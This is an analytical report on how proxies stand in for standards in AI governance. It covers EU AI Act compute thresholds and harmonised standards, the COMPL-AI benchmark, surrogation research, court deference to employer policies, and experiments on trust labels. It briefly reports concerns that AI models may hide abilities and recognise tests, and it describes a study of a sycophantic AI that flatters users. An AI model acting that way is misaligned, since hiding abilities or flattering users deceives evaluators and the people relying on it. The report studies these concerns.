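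Anthropic recognises part of the problem. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned AI, the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. The company also accepts that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may be better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes such objections at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

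One partial remedy is for a company to set intermediate warning levels and record the scores that trigger them before testing begins. A feasibility score of 5 out of 10 might require a longer exercise with better tools, and a score of 7 might require the safeguards for the higher threshold. Partial evidence of danger would then lead to action, and outsiders could see when a company had ignored its own trigger. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, though, and a company could choose them badly. Anthropic says in its policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research.

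## Statutes: when the law itself gives a substitute its authority

A company's announcement that its model has not crossed a threshold has no legal force. But a legislature can write a proxy into a statute and specify what follows from it, and anyone who then treats the proxy as authoritative is reading the law correctly. New York City's hiring law requires a calculation but attaches no legal conclusion to the result. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does attach legal conclusions to some proxies.

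Two presumptions in the EU AI Act matter most here. The first is that a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is among the most capable if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. The second is that a "high-risk" system, such as one used in education or law enforcement, meets the legal requirements if its provider followed certain technical standards. The Act's text shows who gave these proxies their authority and on what conditions, but separate evidence is needed to show that computing power or compliance with the standards tracks the risk.

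### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The legislators were worried about models that pose "systemic risks", which they thought resulted from particularly high capabilities. *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, classifies a model with such capabilities as having systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and protect it against cyberattacks.

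Testing every model thoroughly enough to settle whether it has high-impact capabilities would be slow and would invite argument, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a shortcut. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by 6. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

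6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just below the line. With 18 trillion tokens, the same model would use 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations and cross it. The two versions would probably perform almost identically.

The figure leaves out the quality of the data, the efficiency of the training method, the tools the model can use and the number of people who use it. Over time, it can become too high for some models and too low for others. If a developer finds a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result, a model that used to take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations now takes 5 × 10²⁴ and drops below the threshold, although it is just as capable. The legal definition of high-impact capabilities also depends on the best models, which keep improving. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations could have been among the best in 2023 but would be far behind the best in late 2026, even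 though the law still presumes that it matches them.

The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

Nothing in the Act shows how often the presumption is right. To find out, researchers would have to test models above and below the compute threshold. They would need to check separately whether compute is a good guide to capability and whether very capable models are especially dangerous.

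### Overturning the presumption

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider could presumably submit poor test results, but it bears the burden of proof.

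The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, cover much that compute leaves out, including benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of registered users. They also include the model's reach in the EU market, for which the law uses another numerical proxy. It presumes a high impact from reach once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

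A provider whose model falls below the compute threshold is also supposed to notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities. But the provider has to reach that conclusion itself, without a compute figure that settles the question, and it has little reason to investigate closely. Missed models are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than false alarms, which providers have good reason to contest.

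A model that exceeds the compute threshold faces extra duties rather than a ban, so the threshold works as a screen, much like the four-fifths rule of 1978. The law also provides a way to correct cases where the threshold wrongly includes or excludes a model.

### Harmonised standards

For high-risk systems, the Act grants authority in more steps. The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations to turn the legal requirements into technical standards, which are called harmonised standards once finished. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write the AI standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its experts come from industry, society and academia and apply through their national standards bodies.

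The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, but only once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal. A provider normally has to show that its system meets the law's requirements. Under the presumption, a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short. Most providers may also assess their own systems, so this authority may be the first outsider to examine the system.

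Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on data quality creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on human oversight. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, add that the standards are voluntary and that providers who follow them remain responsible for meeting the law itself.

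Other substitutes in the Act have more or less authority than this:

| Substitute | What it stands in for | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | High-impact capabilities | Presumption that the provider can contest |
| Harmonised standard | The requirements it covers | Presumption of conformity |
| Compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under certain conditions | The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements | "Deemed" compliance |
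| Code of practice that the Commission judges adequate | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Providers may rely on it, but get no presumption |

In a statute, "deemed" usually leaves less room for argument than "presumed", so legislators can choose through their wording how much trust a proxy gets. Nobody makes that choice when a newspaper describes an audit as proof that software is fair.

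The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

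One reason for the delay was that the standards were late. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026, and in July legislators still described the standards as delayed. National authorities were also behind schedule. Still, legislators postponed binding requirements partly because a voluntary way of meeting them was not ready. They expected many companies to depend on it in practice.

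### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The legislators meant something broader, and the Commission told the standards organisations that accuracy means a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural, and that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must declare their metrics and results in the instructions for use.

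Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the detection of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to show how much the choice of metric matters. They cite an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system could get a similar score by always answering "no melanoma".

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have melanoma. System A calls everyone healthy. It is right about 980 people, so it is 98% accurate, but it finds no cancers. Systems B and C actually examine the images:

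| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (recall) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 | 98 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Flagged people who have melanoma (precision) | none flagged | 15.5% | 54.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 90.0% | 79.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanoma patients and the share of healthy people whom the system classifies correctly. A and C would meet a minimum accuracy of 95%, but B, which finds the most cancers, would not. Only B would meet a minimum recall of 85%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is higher for C (0.57) than for B (0.26). All these figures are correct and come from the same 1,000 patients.

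Choosing between B and C requires a judgment about harm. B finds six more melanomas than C but wrongly alarms 88 more people, or about 15 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Someone who considers a missed melanoma more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer B. Ordinary accuracy weights the two errors equally, which few patients would accept. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such ratio is controversial, because it implies that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system.

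System A cannot do the task it was designed for, so it would fail the Act's requirement if an authority applied that requirement properly. It could pass only if someone reduced "an appropriate level of accuracy" to a single percentage.

B's recall of 90% comes from only 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If two of the 20 patients had dark skin, the test would provide almost no evidence of how well B works for people with dark skin, although providers must document accuracy for relevant groups. The right minimum also depends on how a hospital uses the system. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should be at least as good as the dermatologist, but a weaker one could still be useful as an extra check for people who would otherwise see only a general practitioner.

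Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but not to say which error rates are acceptable. Standards organisations usually avoid hard ethical questions, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The standard is unfinished, but the prediction is plausible. If they are right, legislators will have required an "appropriate" level of accuracy, the standard will describe a procedure for choosing that level, and the provider will choose it.

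A provider that followed the procedure might claim a presumption that its level was appropriate, even though nobody outside the company had set that level. An authority could reply that a standard about procedure does not cover the level itself. The wording of Article 40 seems to support the authority, but no court has ruled on this.

### COMPL-AI, a benchmark suite without legal standing

Some developers wanted to measure compliance before any standards existed. In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI linked the Act's requirements to existing benchmarks and tested 12 models in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024). They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

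Their coverage of the Act's six ethical principles was uneven:

- They tested robustness, resistance to attacks, general ability, bias, toxicity and whether a model admits to being an AI.
- They found no adequate test for explainability or for corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's output.
- They derived no technical requirement from the principle of human agency and oversight, because they tested models in isolation and oversight depends on the system around the model.
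- Their tests of privacy and copyright checked whether a model had memorised certain personal details or popular books. Without access to the training data, they had to guess what to look for.
- For interpretability, they measured only how well a model's confidence matched its correctness.

Guldimann and colleagues describe the privacy and copyright tests as largely ineffective because almost every model got a nearly perfect score. Those scores still count towards each model's overall result, which is the average of its scores on five principles. Leaving out privacy and data governance would lower GPT-4 Turbo, the top model, from 0.84 to 0.80 and Llama 2-7B, one of the two lowest-scoring models, from 0.72 to 0.65, so the ineffective tests helped the weaker model more.

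Averaging also hides failures. GPT-4 Turbo's score for transparency combines three high marks with a zero for traceability, because it had no built-in watermark to identify its text as artificial:

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

A provider cannot legally make up for unmarked output by doing well on a coding test. (The duty to mark output did not apply in 2024. It began in August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market.)

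Guldimann and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 models is "fully compliant" with the Act, but they also say that they cannot turn the scores into conclusive statements about compliance until there are official standards. The first claim rests mainly on how little developers had published about their training and data, so it conflicts with the second less than it seems to. It is still too strong because, as Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge, developers may give regulators information that they do not publish.

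Other people's descriptions did not always include the caveats. Reuters' *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported that prominent models were "falling short of European regulations". It described the tool as "welcomed by" EU officials, which BusinessWorld's *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* changed to "supported by". According to Euronews (2024), the Commission had welcomed it as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. The headline of *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* describes the study as measuring compliance, but the text explains that the framework is unofficial. In December, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) repeated the finding that no model was fully compliant.

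The makers contributed to this impression. INSAIT (2024) announced the "first compliance-centered evaluation" of public models. LatticeFlow's chief executive told Euronews that companies did not know how to prove compliance and that he would soon meet Apple and OpenAI to discuss it. His description of the problem was fair, but it was also a good sales pitch for his company.

A perfect COMPL-AI score would not shift the burden of proof, whereas following a harmonised standard would, even if the standard contained only a procedure and no test of the model. COMPL-AI could still provide better evidence about a particular model, because it includes published test results. A buyer therefore needs to ask about both legal authority and the quality of the evidence.

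### Predictable rules and private standard-setters

Fixed legal proxies have advantages. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, when it cannot yet know how capable the model will be. The same threshold applies to every company, and the Commission can enforce the duty to notify without first establishing what a model can do. Kaplow attributes these benefits to rules.

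In the July 2026 regulation, the legislators argue that standards also reduce legal uncertainty, lower costs for small companies and make member states less likely to apply the law differently. A small company can follow a published standard much more easily than it can defend its own reading of "appropriate" to several national authorities.

A proxy set by law also has a known author and a procedure for changing it. Anyone who thinks the 10²⁵ threshold is wrong can ask the Commission to amend it. Nobody was similarly responsible for the 0.8 threshold that spread through fairness toolkits.

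Critics of harmonised standards object that they let private organisations decide questions about people's rights. For example, how many innocent people a police system may wrongly flag is partly a political question, but voters cannot remove the members of a standards committee. Large companies can also more easily pay staff to spend years writing standards. The Commission has some control because it requests the standards, and a standard gives no presumption of conformity until its reference is published in the Official Journal, but this is a weak check on any single technical choice in a long document.

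But if Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right, the standard-writers will mostly leave these questions to each provider. That could be worse, because a committee at least brings together people from different organisations, whereas a company choosing between Systems B and C may never have to explain its choice to anyone who disagrees.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to report their metrics separately and document the value judgments behind them. An authority could then see that a company had accepted six more missed melanomas in exchange for 88 fewer false alarms, and challenge that decision. They reject uniform thresholds because high-risk uses vary so much, and this argument is convincing for the Act as a whole. But for one narrow use, such as melanoma screening in a defined population, a medical regulator could reasonably set a minimum recall after a public consultation.

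## Experiments and court records: how a measure comes to be accepted as the standard

A legal presumption specifies when an authority must accept a proxy. Most proxies in AI evaluation have no such backing, but people rely on them anyway. The research on why comes mainly from accounting and employment law, with a smaller set of recent experiments on AI labels.

### Managers and their measures

Surrogation can happen in a company that wants to build lasting relationships with customers and tracks its progress with a satisfaction survey. A manager can spend the budget on training staff to solve difficult problems or on vouchers for customers who fill in the survey. The vouchers may raise the score more. A manager who chooses them for that reason, and no longer asks whether the relationships will improve, is surrogating.

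In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in Translation*) found more surrogation when managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. They had predicted this from the theory of attribute substitution, in which someone facing a hard question (is the strategy working?) answers an easier one (did the score go up?) instead. Using several measures presumably makes this substitution harder because when they disagree, a manager has to think about what they are supposed to measure.

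Choi, Hecht and Tayler also studied managers who help to set the strategy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that choosing the strategy reduced surrogation. To their surprise, they did not find the same effect for deliberating about it, although deliberation is a large part of choosing. They conclude that making the actual choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. It can be necessary only among forms of involvement, since their earlier experiments had reduced surrogation by changing the pay.

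A more flexible measurement system can also help under some conditions. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on product innovation that varied the system's flexibility and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed faster and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, recorded brain activity while people processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures, which fits the idea that a score is easier to grasp than a goal such as customer loyalty. More brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation,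 which they interpret as support for the view that thinking harder reduces it. But this is a correlation, and the 2013 result on deliberation counts against the simplest version of that view, because managers who had deliberated about a strategy had presumably thought about it.

Some AI developers are in a similar position to these managers. A team's bonus or launch date may depend on one benchmark, and its members may have had no say in what the benchmark is meant to represent. If the results carry over, adding measures should help, provided they differ. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often rank models alike, which suggests that a second benchmark can repeat the first. The pay experiments are weaker evidence about buyers and journalists, who read the score but earn nothing from it.

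### Judges and employers' policies

Judges resemble outside readers more closely, because they have to decide what an organisation's evidence about itself is worth. The law professor and sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of *legal endogeneity*, which holds that organisations help to shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. US civil rights law does not prescribe particular policies or offices for preventing discrimination, and employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Their lawyers told them that these structures offered protection, then argued the same in court. Over time, judges began to treat the structures as signs of a fair employer.

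Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) by measuring how often judges reasoned this way. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* to see who won.

The data are 1,024 opinions from federal trial and appeal courts between 1965 and 1999. The researchers took every fiftieth case from about 51,000 decisions in the legal database Westlaw. Law students, each with at least 100 hours of training, recorded how judges treated 45 types of structure. A judge counted as deferring to a structure if they used it as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or while ignoring strong evidence that it was not. This definition is narrow, because it excludes judges who analyzed a structure even minimally and approved it.

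In one case they describe, an employee sued over harassment by her supervisor. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court ruled for the employer anyway, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common. Krieger and colleagues found it in no appeals court opinions before 1980 but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In the trial courts, the share rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999.

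Employees were also much more likely to lose when judges deferred. Krieger and colleagues estimated how each structure changed the odds that an employee would win at least part of the case, after adjusting for the court, the legal claims, the year and the plaintiff's characteristics. Each structure that a judge deferred to multiplied the odds by e^(−1.10), or about 0.33. Each structure that a judge examined and found adequate multiplied them by e^(−1.19), or about 0.30. An employee who would otherwise have had an even chance would therefore have a chance of

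0.33 / (1 + 0.33) ≈ 25%

after deference to one structure, and about 23% after a judge had examined one and approved it. An unexamined policy was worth almost as much to the employer as one that had survived scrutiny.

The association was stronger for liberal judges. The researchers scored judges' politics from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Their estimates imply that deference to one structure cut the odds to about a fifth for a judge at −0.5 and to about half for a judge at 0.5. The researchers suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the trappings of due process.

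Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether deference caused the rulings, since a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then cite the policy as a justification. They give two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the association between deference and rulings for employers. The association was strongest among the judges who were generally most sympathetic to employees. It also held when employers in intentional discrimination cases asked for judgment without a trial. Judges may not draw inferences against the employee at that stage, and deferring to the policy breaks that rule, so a judge looking for a safe justification would be unwise to use it.

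These are good arguments against deliberate excuse-making, but some of the cases may have been weak. The analysis did not directly measure the evidence of discrimination, and a judge who sees little such evidence may not examine the employer's policies.

Experiments can get around this problem. Krieger and colleagues cite 2013 work in which Kaiser and colleagues gave people descriptions of hypothetical organisations. When a description included diversity structures, white people and men saw the organisation as fairer to minorities and women, even if they had also read facts showing that it disadvantaged those groups. The structures caused the belief in that experiment, but rating a fictional company is very different from deciding a lawsuit.

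### From personnel policies to algorithm audits

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that AI policy is also subject to legal endogeneity. It draws on Waldman's work on privacy law, where ambiguous statutes and rules about process let companies' lawyers and consultants define compliance. Regulators without specific requirements to enforce increasingly took the companies' structures as evidence of compliance.

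The word "audit" is vague enough for the same thing to happen. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that a law calling for an audit may mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) reviewed British and EU laws on online platforms and argue that the power to settle such questions is moving from politics and research to the law, which recognises certain actors as legitimate auditors. If those actors all use the same method, "audit" could come to mean that method in practice.

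New York's hiring audits could come to be accepted in the same way. An employer might present a published audit as a defence in a discrimination case, and a judge might accept it without asking about missing applicants or the real cut-off, which would be deference in Krieger and colleagues' sense. This is still a prediction, because nobody appears to have counted court opinions on algorithm audits as Edelman and colleagues did for personnel policies.

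Courts might treat audits differently. The opinions in the sample are at least 27 years old and mostly concern policies whose effects are hard to see from outside. An opposing expert can recalculate an impact ratio if the court orders the employer to hand over the data. The adversarial process also gives the opposing side a reason to look for flaws. A company buying hiring software has no opponent to point them out, so buyers may be more trusting than judges.

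### Labels on AI systems

Researchers have also directly tested whether a label makes people trust an AI system, with conflicting results. Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*. They found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high.

In three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) also found that labels increased both. The first compared a label with no label among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, most of them young, university-educated and living in Germany. In another, a label listing principles of trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. This could put a vendor who accurately calls a report an "impact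 ratio analysis" at a disadvantage to a competitor who advertises a seal.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no effect on trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had a human adviser. The others had an AI called FinBot with either no assurance, a certificate from TÜV (a German agency best known for inspecting cars) or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. TÜV did not yet certify AI systems, but the researchers used its name because it was familiar.

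| | No assurance | Certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and investment were not statistically significant. The study was large enough to make a big effect on trust unlikely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and their spread, allows for an increase of at most about 0.1 points on the five-point scale for either the certificate or the proof. The investment results do less to rule out an effect, and Tausch and colleagues think the higher median for the proof deserves further study.

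People with the "proved" FinBot felt they understood it better than people given no assurance did, by about half a standard deviation, though very few in the "proved" group could have followed a real proof. They had also read more about FinBot, which may fully explain the difference.

The wording may explain why the certificate did so little to increase trust. Participants read that TÜV had tested FinBot's standards and processes, then that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Real seals seldom include such a disclaimer, and the vendors who announced that they had "passed" New York's audits did not add one. The result could therefore mean that certificates do not increase trust, or that a plain disclaimer prevents them from doing so.

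Another possibility is that labels help only systems that people do not already trust much. Wischnewski and colleagues offered this explanation in 2024 when they too found that AI certification labels had no effect. In the FinBot study, learning whether the investment had made or lost money affected trust much more than the type of assurance did. Buyers of AI systems rarely get such clear feedback.

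These experiments mostly measure whether people trust a label, not whether they know what it covers. Older research on online shopping is more informative on the second question. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal that vouched for a website's business and security practices. The seal raised shoppers' expectations about product quality. This is very close to credibility transfer, because the seal did not cover the products.

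### Changing only the name

Researchers can measure what a name adds by changing only the name. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) came close to this in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. They gave 478 people three scenarios about AI that helps with driving. The scenarios called the AI "trustworthy" for one group and "reliable" for the other, and were otherwise identical. The "trustworthy" group rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent. The groups did not differ significantly on the other 11 outcomes, including general trust.

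Even those two differences are weak evidence. If the 13 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least two significant results about 14% of the time. The groups had also read different definitions beforehand, and neither word is the name of a test.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) kept the content the same and changed the supposed author. People trusted accurate AI-written answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not similarly raise trust in inaccurate answers, so readers were not going by the label alone. But they still put too much trust in inaccurate answers that had no label.

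None of these experiments varies only the name of a test. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show human resources managers the same hiring audit, with a ratio of 0.85 labeled a "disparate impact score" for half of them and a "selection rate ratio" for the rest, and ask how likely a court would be to find the tool lawful. The difference between the groups' answers would be the effect of the name. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations).

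A third group could also read what the ratio leaves out. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives one reason to expect little from such a correction. In its experiment, 2,610 people each discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Labeling it only as an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about its sycophancy lowered trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18.

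These are small effects. With a shift of 0.11, a person who saw the warning would trust the AI's performance less than a person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The warnings also had limited effect on how susceptible people were to the AI's advice. An audit report is very different from a conversation, but a footnote about the audit's limits might similarly change what readers say about it more than how they use it.

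### Five routes for trust

Trust could pass from a standard to a proxy in at least five ways, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Route | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | Dorsch and Deroy found two differences in 13 outcomes between "trustworthy" and "reliable" AI | Mostly inferred |
| Expert involvement | People trusted accurate medical answers more under a doctor's name | Direct for advice, inferred for tests |
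| Numerical precision | Black and colleagues found that people process measures somewhat like concrete words | Inferred |
| Repetition in tools and citations | Judges deferred more as compliance structures became common | Inferred |
| Official acceptance | Krieger and colleagues studied judges, and others tested certification labels | Direct, with mixed results |

Official acceptance has the most evidence behind it. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), responsible authorities and personal experience seemed to increase trust the most, although the interviewees usually did not specify whether they meant trust in labels or in AI in general. In these studies, authority comes from the reader's belief about an institution, so it does not require a legal presumption.

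The effect of repetition is especially hard to isolate. The 80% threshold spread through fairness toolkits, but each developer may have copied it for convenience without becoming more convinced that it was right. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to vary how often people see a claim and then measure how strongly they believe it. The effect of numerical precision needs a similar test. For example, researchers could give some readers a ratio of 0.84 and tell others that one group's selection rate was "somewhat lower".

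A measure often gains acceptance in several ways at once. HealthBench was developed with physicians, produces numerical scores and appears in the system cards of a leading developer. A buyer may trust it for any of these reasons, or because they read its documentation and decided the benchmark was good.

### Confusion or convenience

People may knowingly rely on a weak proxy for the standard because it is cheap, available and easy to defend if something goes wrong.

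The surrogation research does not fully separate these explanations, because Choi and colleagues define surrogation as acting as though the measure were the thing of interest. A manager who knows that the survey is poor but earns a bonus from it may behave just like one who has forgotten that the survey is only a measure. Managers surrogate less when they have chosen the strategy, which fits confusion better than convenience. They presumably have much the same financial reason to raise the score as managers who didn't choose it, so convenience alone would not explain the difference.

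Krieger and colleagues think that much judicial deference is unconscious, but some lawyers and compliance staff plainly act deliberately. In Waldman's account of privacy law, professionals use the law's ambiguity to protect their employers, and they can do so without any illusions about how well the resulting procedures protect privacy.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. People who are confused should change their decisions when they learn what a proxy omits. People who use it for convenience already know what it omits, and they will change only if relying on it causes them more trouble or a better measure becomes easier to use. The warning-label experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, since people whose opinions shifted slightly may not have absorbed the warning or may have thought the advice was good anyway.

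Both explanations can apply to the same audit. A vendor's compliance officer may know that a ratio of 0.85 does not show that a tool is lawful, but still write "passed" on the website because customers like to see it. A customer may then believe the tool has met the legal standard. A clearer label could help the customer, but the officer would have little reason to write one unless the customer asked for it or a regulator penalised the claim.
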